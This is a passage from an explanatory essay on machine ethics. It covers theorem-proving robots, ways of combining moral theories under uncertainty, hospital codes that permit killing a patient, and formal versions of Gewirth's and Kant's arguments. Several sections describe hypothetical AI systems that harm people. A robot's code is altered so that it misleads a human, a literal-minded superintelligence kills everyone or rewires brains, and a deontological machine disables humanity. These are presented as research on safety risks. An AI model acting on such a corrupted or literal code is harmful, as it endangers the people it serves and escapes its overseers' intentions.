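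### Asking the people affected

Nallur proposes that when principles conflict, the robot should use the one its immediate stakeholders prefer for that kind of case. The example is a telepresence robot in elder care, which follows a person around with a camera so that relatives and caregivers can be "present". If a caregiver needs access while the patient is in the bedroom and expects privacy, a utilitarian and a deontological process could reach different decisions about turning on the camera.

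If the patient and the caregiver agree in advance which principle should apply in the bedroom, the robot's decision is predictable and needs no general ranking of theories. They could choose a different principle for the lounge. But the camera there films other residents too, so the designers must decide whether those residents count as immediate stakeholders. The designers must also decide what happens when the patient and the caregiver disagree, which is likely because the proposal is meant for cases where access and privacy conflict.

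Nallur acknowledges that there may never be a deterministic way to choose between formalized principles in real cases. He also sees an advantage in letting a robot break rules, because people sometimes do so to help others. But he points out that a robot that can ignore one way of reasoning can ignore all of them, and he considers this a reason to vary how much autonomy people give such machines. Letting a robot break rules is hard to combine with the 2006 method, whose proofs are meant to guarantee that the robot keeps to its code.

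### Dividing confidence among theories

People who are unsure which theory is correct can treat the question like uncertainty about the weather. They give each theory a *credence*, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. Each theory also scores the available actions, and philosophers call the score an action's *choiceworthiness*. The best-known proposal, which the philosopher William MacAskill defended, is to choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

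EC(a) = Σ c(t) · t(a)

Here c(t) is the credence in theory t, and t(a) is the score that t gives to action a.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a firefighting robot that has time to search only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, one person has collapsed and will certainly die without help. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. A utilitarian would choose the left-hand room, where the expected number of people saved is two. The deontological theory in the example requires the robot to save the person in immediate danger.

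| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.99 | 0.01 | |
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it has only 1% credence in the theory that recommends this. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. A theory that assigns enormous stakes can determine the decision even when credence in it is very low.

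The result depends on the units. If someone divides both deontological scores by 100, they become −100 and −10. Under that theory, the right-hand room is still the better choice and the left is still ten times as bad. But the totals are now −1.99 for the left and −2.08 for the right, so the robot goes left. Neither theory determines how many utilitarian points a broken duty is worth, so whoever sets that number decides which room the robot enters.

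Some theories may not supply such scores. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) distinguishes theories whose scores can be compared with other theories' scores, theories whose scores cannot, and theories that only rank the options. A simple ban on killing might belong to the last group, since it ranks some actions as worse than others without specifying how much worse.

Szabo and colleagues propose comparing actions by their weighted median score instead of their average, and prove that this method is not fanatical. In the example, the utilitarian scores are the medians, so the robot goes left. With only two theories, however, the one with more than half the credence always determines the choice, so a theory with 49% has no influence. The method still requires the scores to be on a common scale.

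Voting is another option. As Kolker and colleagues describe Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), each theory has a limited supply of votes, and the system learns to use them on the decisions most important under that theory. This prevents a theory from gaining control just because its numbers are larger, but designers have to set the limit for each theory. They also have to set the credences, which Ecoffet and Lehman take from the designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders.

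More recently, Szabo and Modgil (2026) questioned whether the credences should stay the same in every situation. In *Accounting for Context*, they put the robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. But it has little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian judgement about the insulin is unreliable.

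Szabo and Modgil represent this with a reliability of 0.1, which applies only to utilitarianism and only to the left-hand room. One of their methods takes the lower of the credence and the reliability, which gives 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, and then rescales them to 0.2 and 0.8. The credences for the right-hand room stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Utilitarianism scores the rooms 1 for left and 0 for right, and deontology scores them 0 and 3:

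- Left: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2
- Right: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

The robot therefore saves the patient. It would also have done so without the adjustment, because the left-hand room would then have scored only 0.6.

Adjusting credences separately for each action can also make the robot reject the option that scores highest under every theory. In a second example, the left-hand room scores 1 and the right-hand room 0 under act utilitarianism. The rooms score 4 and 3 under two-level utilitarianism, in which an agent normally follows rules but calculates consequences in new situations. If the two theories have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 for the left-hand room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the weighted totals are 2.2 and 2.61, and the robot goes right.

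Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods, including both of the adjustments they propose. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined data, and argue that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context. But the reversal comes from giving more weight to the theory with the higher scores when judging the right-hand room. The overseers might reasonably reject a method that can overrule all the theories they installed, especially since they would also have to choose the reliability figures.

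Overseers could install any of these methods as an axiom, such as "an action is permissible if and only if no alternative has a higher expected choiceworthiness." The prover would then have a single standard of permission, so it would have no conflict to resolve. But the axiom would be a new ethical code. A deontologist who believes that killing is always wrong would reject it because it allows a killing whenever the other theories' scores are high enough.

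## What is gained by leaving the code open, and what does a proof then guarantee?

Every way of combining codes leaves somebody with another ethical choice to make, but engineers can start building before anyone makes it. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, separate two challenges. One is to settle what ethical conduct a machine should exhibit and who gets to decide this. The other is to build a machine that follows the chosen code and whose compliance a regulator can confirm. Marija Slavkovik, a computer scientist at the University of Bergen, keeps these questions apart in later slides, *Machine ethics*, where she also asks how anyone can tell whether a machine is morally competent.

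### Building and checking before anyone agrees

In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues report a similar division of labour from a research seminar. Philosophers put ethics into a form a machine can use, and computer scientists and roboticists implement it.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) left the code open in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They modelled a robot that predicts the consequences of its actions and steps in to keep people out of danger. Its program ranks individuals first and outcomes second, and the researchers assumed that somebody else had already settled the ranking. They could therefore build and check the program while people still disagreed about whose safety comes first. But they had to guess what form the answer would take. They expect simple rankings to fail in the home, where a resident's privacy may conflict with a duty to report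 what the robot has seen.

The separation also helps auditors, who can check a robot against a named code without endorsing that code. Dennis and Slavkovik describe ETHAN, a system that chooses among emergency plans. Each plan is labelled with the ethical concerns it would violate, and a code ranks the concerns by seriousness. To test ETHAN, researchers replaced the planner with a component that attached labels at random. They then examined all the combinations with a model checker, a program that goes through every possible run of a system. The check confirmed that ETHAN selected a plan only if every other plan carried a label for a more serious concern.

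However, the result depends on the labels. If the planner fails to notice that a plan would injure somebody, ETHAN may choose that plan and still pass the audit. Checking whether a robot succeeds in the world is even harder. Researchers also calculated the probability that the robot that protects people from danger would rescue a moving human on a five-by-five grid. The probabilities differed greatly from those in laboratory experiments, largely because the grid was so unlike the laboratory.

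### Comparing, correcting and revising codes

When two codes give different verdicts on one case, people can look for the source of the disagreement. The four hospital codes allowed a simple comparison of this kind. Anderson and Anderson (2009), in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, offer a more detailed one, in which a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. Without it he risks complications, though probably not severe ones. His doctor can accept the refusal or try again to persuade him, and each option fulfils or violates three duties to some degree:

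| | Respect the patient's autonomy | Avoid harm | Promote welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Two ethicists who disagree about this patient can compare their numbers. If the numbers match, they must disagree about how to weigh the duties.

Dilemmas of this type have 18 possible profiles. The Andersons gave a learning program the answers to four of them, taken from the literature on medical ethics, and it produced a principle that gave the right answer for the other 14. Under this principle, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to promote welfare. This patient's decision is fully autonomous, so the doctor should accept it. The Andersons believe that ethicists had followed this principle without ever stating it.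 The 14 right answers show that the principle matches the ethicists' judgements, which could be mistaken.

Comparing the numbers can also reveal a gap in how the cases are represented. If two cases have the same profile but ethicists recommend different actions, the description lacks a relevant feature or the scale is too coarse.

The Rensselaer group had to be similarly explicit in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), which proposes guns that lock when firing them would be wrong. The prover needed an axiom about why killing is wrong, and the researchers chose the reason that killing prevents a person from reaching any of their future goals. The prover could not use this axiom to protect a newborn baby, who may not have any goals yet, even though the reason sounds sensible in English. Somebody would have to add another reason.

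Codes also need revising after a robot is in use. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, point out that ethical requirements differ between regions and can change quickly, and that building a customized robot for every site is difficult. They instead tune the robot's character to the place where it works, and show in a simulated care home that tuning changes how the robot treats an elderly resident. In his part of the paper by Nallur and colleagues, Vivek Nallur adds that people and buildings adapt to the machines around them, which makes early technical choices hard to reverse. He would like machines to be able to switch to a better way of reasoning when somebody invents one.

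### Valid and sound arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All hospital robots are made of wood, R1 is a hospital robot, so R1 is made of wood" is valid but unsound. A prover checks validity but takes the axioms as given, so it cannot show that an argument is sound.

Bringsjord and colleagues want robots to behave in a "certifiably ethical" way, with a proof of permission for every meaningful action. Under the harsh hospital code J, the same prover can supply that proof for ending H1's life support:

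1. J is in force.
2. J → ⊙₁ term, the content of the code.
3. ⊙₁ term, from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens.
4. ¬⊙₁ ¬term, because an agent's duties cannot conflict in MADL.
5. R1 is permitted to end the life support, because "permissible" means "not forbidden".

Whether this argument is sound depends on what "ought" means. If line 3 means that R1 really ought to end the life support, an opponent of J will reject line 2, since putting a code in force does not make it right. If line 3 means only that the code requires R1 to do so, line 2 is true by definition and the argument is sound, but its conclusion is only that J permits the killing. That may be all an auditor needs to know, but H1 would want to know whether the killing is really permissible, and the proof gives her no information about that.

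Dennis and Slavkovik consider DCEC's reasoning correct as long as the concepts people supply capture the values of the community the system serves. Even that may not be enough, because a community can hold bad values. They also note that machine ethics researchers usually assume, often without saying so, that the robot already has the complex and subtle information it needs about its situation.

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that our confidence that a machine follows correct moral rules cannot exceed our confidence that the rules are correct. Suppose the overseers are 70% confident in their code and, after testing, 95% confident that the robot follows it. If the two judgments are independent, the overseers should be about 67% confident that the robot follows a correct code. A proof that raises the 95% to 99.9% raises the total to just under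 70%, and no further proof about the robot can raise it above 70%. The robot may still do the right thing more than 70% of the time, since a mistaken code can give correct answers in most cases.

Overseers often judge an ethical code by trying it on cases they can think of. This is testing, which the Rensselaer group considers too weak for verifying the robot's software.

### One changed line

A code that is easy to revise is also easy to corrupt. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, imagine a woman playing a shell game against a swindler, who has hidden a ball under one of the cups. Her robot, Walter, uses X-ray vision to point out the right cup, and stops her when she reaches for the wrong one.

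The researchers built a version of this with two Nao robots, humanoids 60 cm tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Two marked spots served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. A red robot played the human and walked towards a button without knowing whether it was the correct one. A blue robot played Walter and knew which button was correct.

About once a second, the blue robot considered five actions: doing nothing, going to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. For each action, it simulated where both robots would end up. It inferred the human's goal from the direction of her movement, and assumed that she would go wherever it pointed. It then gave each robot's final position a value:

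q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance from the incorrect button. The value is about 0.08 on that button and more than 0.99 a metre away. In the table, q(human) is the value for the red robot and q(robot) is the value for the blue one. The blue robot chose the action with the highest total value, and the researchers changed only the line of code that calculated this total.

| Version | Total value | If the human heads for the incorrect button | If she heads for the correct button |
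|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q(human) | Points to the correct one | Does not interfere |
| Competitive | q(robot) | Goes to the correct one itself | Goes to the correct one itself |
| Aggressive | −q(human) | Does nothing | Points to the incorrect one |

The aggressive robot gains nothing from the human's loss. It harms her using the same predictions that the ethical robot uses to help her. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that any robot that protects people well must be able to predict what they will do and what would hurt them, and that anyone who can change its goal can use those abilities against the people it was meant to protect.

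The lesson applies to the hospital robots too, which need no new knowledge about patients or life support when somebody replaces O\* with J\*.

The experiment was small, and a robot programmed to follow Walter's pointing played the human. A real player might stop trusting Walter after losing once. Vanderelst and Winfield also did not try to corrupt a robot without an ethical program, so their results do not show that ethical robots are easier to corrupt than others. Winfield later argued that ethical robots are easier to corrupt in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). Hackers could attack any driverless car, but he thinks one would be much harder to turn into a weapon without a small set of ethical rules to alter. In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) similarly argue that the better a language model distinguishes good from bad, the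 easier it may be for an adversary to reverse its behaviour.

Winfield also worries about manufacturers who build in unethical behaviour for profit, and about users or technicians who choose bad settings, deliberately or by mistake. He recommends that robots have no adjustable ethics settings. This conflicts with Ramanayake and Nallur's proposal, which relies on tuning. By 2018 Winfield had come to doubt that robots such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions, even under strong regulation.

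In response to the threat of hackers, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola say that engineers can put the ethical reasoning into hardware that nobody can alter, though they admit that the problem needs a longer discussion. If the hardware contains the ethical code as well as the prover, the hospital cannot revise the code without replacing the hardware. If it contains only the prover, a hacker can still replace the code.

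The 2006 method offers some protection against a hacker who deletes the code. Winfield describes a safeguard in which a robot checks its ethical rules with a secure server and, if the check fails, keeps operating without them. A robot that needs a proof of permission would instead stop, because without a code it could not prove that anything was permissible. But the method does not protect against a hacker who installs J\*, because the robot could then use J\* to prove that its actions were permissible.

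### Known theories, followed exactly

A code can also do harm when everyone involved is honest. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask what would happen if a vastly powerful machine followed a known moral theory to the letter. They imagine a genie that gives you fifty years to supply a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe, forever and without exceptions. The genie causes trouble because it has enough power to use methods that nobody expected and takes its instructions literally, without the common sense that people apply to each other's words.

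They go through several theories:

- A machine that maximizes pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating a single moment of extreme pleasure.
- A machine that minimizes human suffering might painlessly kill everyone, since there would then be nobody left to suffer.
- A machine that maximizes the satisfaction of human desires might rewire people's brains so that they want only to lie on the ground. This is easier than satisfying their present desires, which conflict.
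- A machine with a rule against harming humans needs definitions of "harm" and "human". If "harm" means pain, the problems with pleasure return.

Muehlhauser and Helm admit they cannot show that every theory would fail. They invite readers to work through the theories they leave out, including rule utilitarianism, virtue theories and contract theories. They also agree with the Rensselaer group, citing its 2005 paper, that a safe machine needs explicit goals, but stating a bad goal exactly would only help the machine pursue it.

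How far the argument applies to a logicist robot depends on the code. Act utilitarianism gives a robot something to maximize, while a hospital rule about pain medication does not. Even under act utilitarianism, a robot that can only deliver medicine could do only limited damage. The damage a robot could do grows with the number of actions available to it, so for a very capable machine, much of the risk lies in the choice of code, which the method leaves to the robot's overseers.

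D'Alessandro argues that standard versions of deontology need not be safer, even though they usually include strong prohibitions on harm. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone. Creating a person causes all the pains and pleasures of that person's life. If causing pain is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and in most lives they are not, then having children is wrong.

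Most deontologists would not let a machine kill people to stop them from having children. But some think that an agent may commit a lesser wrong now to avoid committing greater ones later. A machine that expected people to use it to create enormous numbers of new beings might therefore disable humanity first. A person who reached this conclusion would probably take it as evidence against the theory, but a prover would still derive it because each step follows from the axioms.

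### A confident wrong answer

Bringsjord and colleagues answer worries about bad codes by saying that human overseers choose the code, and that a robot stops and consults them if it reaches no verdict.

The first reply works only if the overseers choose well. The second reply is a real safeguard when a code is incomplete. But the robot stops because a proof is missing, and a false axiom can supply proofs as readily as a true one:

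| What the prover finds | Is the code right about this case? | What the robot does | Does it consult the overseers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is permissible | Yes | Acts correctly | No |
| The action is permissible | No | Acts wrongly | No |
| The action is forbidden | No | Wrongly refuses | No |
| No verdict | The code does not settle it | Suspends its behaviour | Yes |

R1 under code J belongs in the second row. The proof takes only five lines, so nothing prompts R1 to consult anyone before it ends H1's life support. If J had been vaguer, the question might have stayed undecided and H1 might have lived.

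Suspension can also do harm. If R2 stops to consult its overseers about H2's pain medication, she has to wait for the medication, and O\* forbids that delay. A driverless car about to hit somebody has no time to consult anyone.

Overseers could check a code for wrong answers before installing it. They could use the prover to check whether J permits R1 to end a patient's life support without human authorization, find that it does, and reject the code. This works well for any conclusion that somebody thinks to check, but a hospital would probably not have thought to check whether its code forbids having children.

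Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, recommend a probationary period during which people review every ethical decision a machine makes. This could reveal mistakes that nobody predicted, but a review after the action is too late for H1. *Acceptable Misalignment* (October 2026) argues that robots that keep learning can never fully match human values, so some incidents will always occur, and designers should aim to reduce them to a level that society can accept.

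A more direct remedy is to make consultation depend on the stakes as well as on whether the prover has an answer. The Andersons suggest that machines should probably not act where ethicists disagree about the right behaviour. That would rule out J, although ethicists can also agree and be wrong. D'Alessandro argues for putting safety ahead of morality when the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, partly because people can usually reverse a precaution but not an extinction.

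A hospital could apply the same reasoning on a smaller scale by requiring a human to authorize any robot's ending of life support, whichever code is in force. H1 would then be safe from a robot acting alone under J. But this requirement is itself an ethical rule, and it works only if the overseers cannot remove it when they exchange the code.

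## Can logic itself show which code is correct?

Every safeguard described so far depends on someone choosing a good code or noticing a bad one. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to remove this dependence by looking for principles that every rational person must accept.

### What consistency rules out

A prover can reject a code that contradicts itself. Let k mean that robot R1 keeps patient H1's life support on, and take two codes of one line each:

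Code A: O k

Code B: O ¬k

Codes A and B are each consistent in SDL. Code A is true if k holds in every acceptable world, and code B is true if k holds in none of them. Installing both would violate axiom A3, and the overseers can use a prover to detect that conflict, but consistency gives them no reason to prefer A to B.

Many other codes pass the same test. Suppose the overseers classify each of ten unrelated actions as obligatory, forbidden or optional. Every combination is consistent, so they still have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 codes to choose from.

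### From "is" to "ought"

The facts alone may not narrow the choice. David Hume complained in 1739 that writers on morality pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. "Hume's law" is the thesis that premises without an "ought" never entail a conclusion with one. If it is true, overseers who delete the ethical code cannot deduce R1's duties from the floor plan and the patients' records.

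The law is false when stated this simply. Charles Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, explains a dilemma that the logician Arthur Prior published in 1960. A hospital version of the dilemma uses the sentence "H1 is asleep or R1 ought to end her life support".

- If this sentence is moral, a moral conclusion follows from the plain fact that H1 is asleep, because "p or q" follows from p.
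- If it is not moral, add the fact that H1 is awake. It then follows that R1 ought to end her life support, and neither premise is moral.

Logicians have since proved more careful versions of the law. Pigden's 1989 version starts from the observation that the first half of the dilemma does not depend on the "ought" for its validity. The argument stays valid if one replaces the clause about R1's duty with "all robots are hedgehogs".

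Russell's version changes only which worlds count as acceptable in a situation. Purely factual premises that are true there stay true after the change. They therefore entail a conclusion about duty only if that conclusion also stays true whichever worlds count as acceptable.

A few conclusions meet this condition. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, discusses the principle that "ought" implies "can". By this principle, if R1 cannot be in two wards at once, it has no duty to be. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, points out that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", and he concludes that Hume's law is false. Russell's limited version of the law allows both inferences. Neither would help the overseers, because R1 can either end the life support or leave it on.

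Anyone can make an argument from facts to duties valid by adding a premise that connects the two, such as "whatever most patients want ought to happen". The dispute then moves to that premise. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) reports debates in which AI agents with different philosophical positions attacked each other's claims about what ought to be. One agent relied on a connecting premise about the structure of lived experience. The adjudicator agreed that such a premise could make the argument valid, but upheld the objection to the argument because the agent had not defended the premise. Nearly all objections of this kind succeeded.

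Moral claims may still be true or false, and one code may well be correct, even though nobody can deduce it from facts alone. Pigden notes that statements about the future cannot be deduced from statements about the past either, yet nobody concludes from this that statements about the future are neither true nor false.

### Principles that most theories share

The philosopher Harry Gensler looked for ethical principles that hardly anyone disputes. His *Formal Ethics* (1996) adds four axioms to ordinary logic. Informally, they require people to be consistent, to take the necessary means to their ends, to practise what they preach, and to judge similar cases alike.

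Suppose a man believes that he ought to kill his neighbour. The rule "if you believe you ought to do something, do it" requires him to do it. Gensler's version only forbids him to hold the belief without acting on it, so he can comply by giving up the belief. DCEC's rule that turns recognized duties into intentions does not offer that option. A robot that accepted the harsh hospital code J would form the intention to end H1's life support.

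Judging similar cases alike rules out favouritism. Supporters of J cannot hold that R1 should end H1's life support merely because she is H1. But they can consistently accept J for anyone in her position, including themselves. Supporters of O\*, which protects H1, can be just as consistent. Gensler's axioms do not settle this disagreement, and he did not present them as a complete ethical theory.

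### Gewirth's argument from agency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to reach a much stronger conclusion in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He starts with what people must accept simply because they act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* and a course handout, Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
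2. I regard that purpose as good, in the sense of worth achieving. Even a burglar regards a burglary as good in this sense.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them. Freedom means controlling what I do by my own unforced choice, and well-being includes life and health.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must also claim a right to them. If I denied having this right, I would accept that other people may take them from me, and so that I may go without them. That contradicts step 4.
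6. My only ground for the claim is that I am an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that all agents have these rights.

Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect everyone's freedom and well-being, and to help people who cannot secure these for themselves when helping would not require a comparable sacrifice. If the argument works, supporters of J contradict themselves, because they claim a right to life for themselves and deny it to H1. But the five people waiting for organs also have rights to well-being, so the principle needs a way to resolve conflicts between rights.

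According to the encyclopedia, the argument shows what every rational agent must *hold* about rights, rather than deriving rights directly from facts about agents. Gewirth hopes to avoid violating Hume's law this way.

### The computer-checked version

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, rebuilt the argument in the proof assistant Isabelle. They first proved that each agent, from its own perspective, has a right to freedom and well-being. In April 2019 they added a stronger theorem, that from each agent's perspective *every* agent has this right. They report in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) that a standard laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second.

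Besides the axioms of the logic, they use nine axioms about agents, goods and duties. In English, with two of them combined in premise 4, these are:

1. Whatever purpose an agent acts on is good for that agent.
2. If an agent needs something for a good purpose, that thing is good for the agent too.
3. Every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose.
4. An agent can have freedom and well-being, and can also lack them.
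5. Being an agent is an essential property of whoever has it.
6. If something is possible, it ought to come about, given that it is necessarily good for some agent.
7. If something ought to be the case, it also ought to be possible.
8. Somebody interferes with something if and only if it cannot come about in the actual circumstances.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that freedom and well-being are necessarily good for every agent. Premises 4 and 6 then imply that every agent ought to have them. Premise 7 then implies that it ought to be possible for every agent to have them, and premise 8 implies that nobody ought to interfere. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a right as this kind of protection from interference, so every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

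The researchers had to add premises 5 to 8 to make the argument valid. The sixth is the most important. In symbols, with □ for the special kind of necessity that the researchers use, it is:

◇φ → O(φ / □Good(a, φ))

This premise brings "ought" into the argument, as Hume's law would lead us to expect. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say it expresses the idea of "seeking the good" and describe it as the weakest premise they could find that makes the proof work. Without the word "necessarily", the premise would make anything an agent regards as good obligatory, including the burglar's loot.

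Gewirth wanted the step from "I" to "everyone" to follow from logic alone, and in the formal proof it does. But premise 6 already applies to what is good for any agent, from every agent's perspective. An egoist thinks that only their own good gives them a reason to act, so they would reject this premise before the proof reached the step to "everyone".

Premise 8 has the odd consequence that if an incurable illness makes somebody's well-being impossible, some agent is interfering with it. The proof replaces "it is possible" with "nobody interferes" inside an obligation, so just deleting one direction of the premise's "if and only if" would probably break the proof.

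Isabelle's model finder also showed that the axioms are consistent by constructing a model with two possible worlds and only one individual. This rules out a proof that succeeds merely because its premises contradict each other, but it does not show that the premises are true of a world with other people in it.

### Which premises do critics reject?

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre accepts that agents need freedom and well-being, but denies that needing something commits anyone to claiming a right to it. He also thinks that rights presuppose socially established rules, so that claiming a right in a society without such rules would be like presenting a cheque where nobody uses money. Pomona College's notes on rationalistic ethics raise a similar problem. Someone whose heart is failing may die without a transplant, but it is not obvious that logic forces them to claim a right to one.

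In the formal version, MacIntyre's objection applies to premise 6 and the steps that follow it. The symbol O does not specify who has a duty, or whether the duty is prudential or moral. "I ought to have freedom" could mean only that I would be foolish to give it up. The conclusion that other people ought not to interfere uses the same symbol, so the proof cannot show whether the meaning of "ought" has changed.

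*If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* defends Gewirth's core argument, and its author came to think that MacIntyre had attacked a position Gewirth did not hold. Gewirth answered MacIntyre's historical point by saying that people can have the concept of a right without a word for it.

The last step is just as controversial. Suppose Agnes must accept that somebody ought to protect her freedom, because she needs it for her purposes. Brian must accept the same about his own freedom. But Agnes does not need Brian's freedom for her own purposes, so it is unclear why she must accept his claim. In *Protagonist and subject in Gewirth's argument for human rights*, Andrew Chitty argues that the early steps are valid only because the person reasoning is also the person they are about, and that the argument as a whole therefore fails.

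The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, who has defended Gewirth for decades, argues that Agnes must accept her claim simply because she is an agent. She must therefore treat being an agent as a sufficient ground for it, and Brian is an agent too. But in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld grants that the argument needs more than deductive and inductive logic. He holds that its "oughts" are requirements of an agent's self-understanding, and that an agent who rejects them misunderstands what it is to be an agent. Isabelle cannot check this philosophical claim about agency.

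In *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012), Beyleveld also acknowledges that Gewirth's claim has met with "widespread scepticism". He therefore offers another argument for people who already accept that all humans are equal in dignity and rights. This argument relies less on the theory of agency, but it starts from a moral premise.

András Kornai proposed in 2014 that Gewirth's principle could constrain very capable AI, because a machine that recognized itself and humans as agents would contradict itself by violating human rights. For a logicist robot, this protection would depend on its axioms. Without premise 6, the robot could violate people's rights and its prover would find no contradiction.

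### Principles from coherent reasons

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim start from the reasons people have for acting. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that the Andersons' medical program relies on ethicists' intuitions, which can be inconsistent or biased. They want to derive principles from what makes a set of reasons coherent. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, develop three:

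- *Generalization*: I must be able to believe rationally that my reasons would still apply if everyone with the same reasons acted as I do.
- *Autonomy*: I must not adopt a plan that I am rationally bound to regard as incompatible with somebody else's ethical plan, unless they have given informed consent.
- *Utility*: among the actions that satisfy the other two principles, I must choose one that I can rationally believe produces at least as much utility as any other.

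All three depend on the idea that reasons are universal. If certain facts justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply.

Their main example is stealing a watch. Let C₁(a) mean that agent a wants an item on display in a shop, C₂(a) that a can get away with stealing it, and A(a) that a steals it. The plan is

C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

where ⇒ₐ means that a takes the two conditions to justify the theft. The plan passes the generalization test only if

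◇ₐP(∀x(C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a))

Here P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe what follows. So a must be able to believe that everyone could have this plan while a still wants the item, can get away with stealing it, and steals it. The plan fails because if everyone stole under these conditions, shops would lock up their watches and a could no longer get away with it.

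The claim about shops is factual, and Kim and colleagues suggest that a system could check it by asking shop owners how they would respond. The "ought" comes from the principle and is not derived from the facts the survey collects.

Hooker and Kim treat the human programmer as the agent because they do not think machines have the autonomy needed to have duties of their own. In the hospital case, a programmer who installs J adopts a plan to end H1's life, which is incompatible with almost any plan H1 has. Under the autonomy principle, the programmer's plan violates H1's autonomy unless she has consented. The benefit to five other patients cannot change this, because the utility principle compares only actions that have already passed the other tests.

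This result counts against J without relying on anyone's ranking of outcomes. But the thief can reply to the generalization test. He can agree that anyone who can get away with stealing has the same reason to steal, and add that if everybody stole, nobody could get away with it, so nobody would have that reason. These beliefs are consistent. To show that he is incoherent, one needs the further premise that he must choose as if he were choosing for everyone, and he would dispute that premise.

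The result also depends on how one describes the plan. For example, an ambulance driver might use the siren because she is late for a meeting with her boss and traffic is heavy. This happens so rarely that she could still get away with it if every driver in that situation did the same, so the narrow plan passes. Hooker and Kim argue that she would probably use the siren whenever it was important to be on time. That more general plan fails because the city would start checking on its drivers if they all followed it. Hooker and Kim require the most general plan that truly describes the agent's reasons, but someone has to find out what those reasons are.

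Even the meaning of autonomy is disputed. In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and a machine must decide whether to notify a supervisor. The Andersons count notification as a violation of the patient's autonomy, but Hooker and Kim do not, because it doesn't interfere with anything the patient plans to do. This disagreement is about which definition of autonomy to use, although Hooker and Kim say their method leaves only matters of fact to human judgement.

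Kim and colleagues use the notation of modal logic without defining a deductive system, and they refer readers to other philosophers for a full defence of their principles. They do not claim to have proved the principles from logic alone. A program could therefore check whether a plan passes the tests without being able to check that they are the right tests.

### Automating Kant

The generalization principle derives from Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on maxims they could will as universal laws. A maxim is a personal policy, such as "I will make a false promise whenever I need money". Thomas Powers asked in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006) whether a computer could test maxims this way. One obstacle is that a universalized maxim rarely contradicts itself. For example, "Everyone makes false promises when they need money" is consistent. A contradiction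 appears only with the added premise that people would stop believing promises, so the machine needs background knowledge about how people behave.

Lavanya Singh later put a version of the test into Isabelle in *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), using the deontic logic by Carmo and Jones that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller adapted for Gewirth's argument. Singh represents a maxim as circumstances, an act and a goal. The prover can derive that acting on certain maxims is forbidden, but a person still has to write the maxim and supply the facts about the world. Philosophers also disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant had in mind, so anyone who formalizes the test has to choose an interpretation of Kant.

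### A code that forbids its own installation

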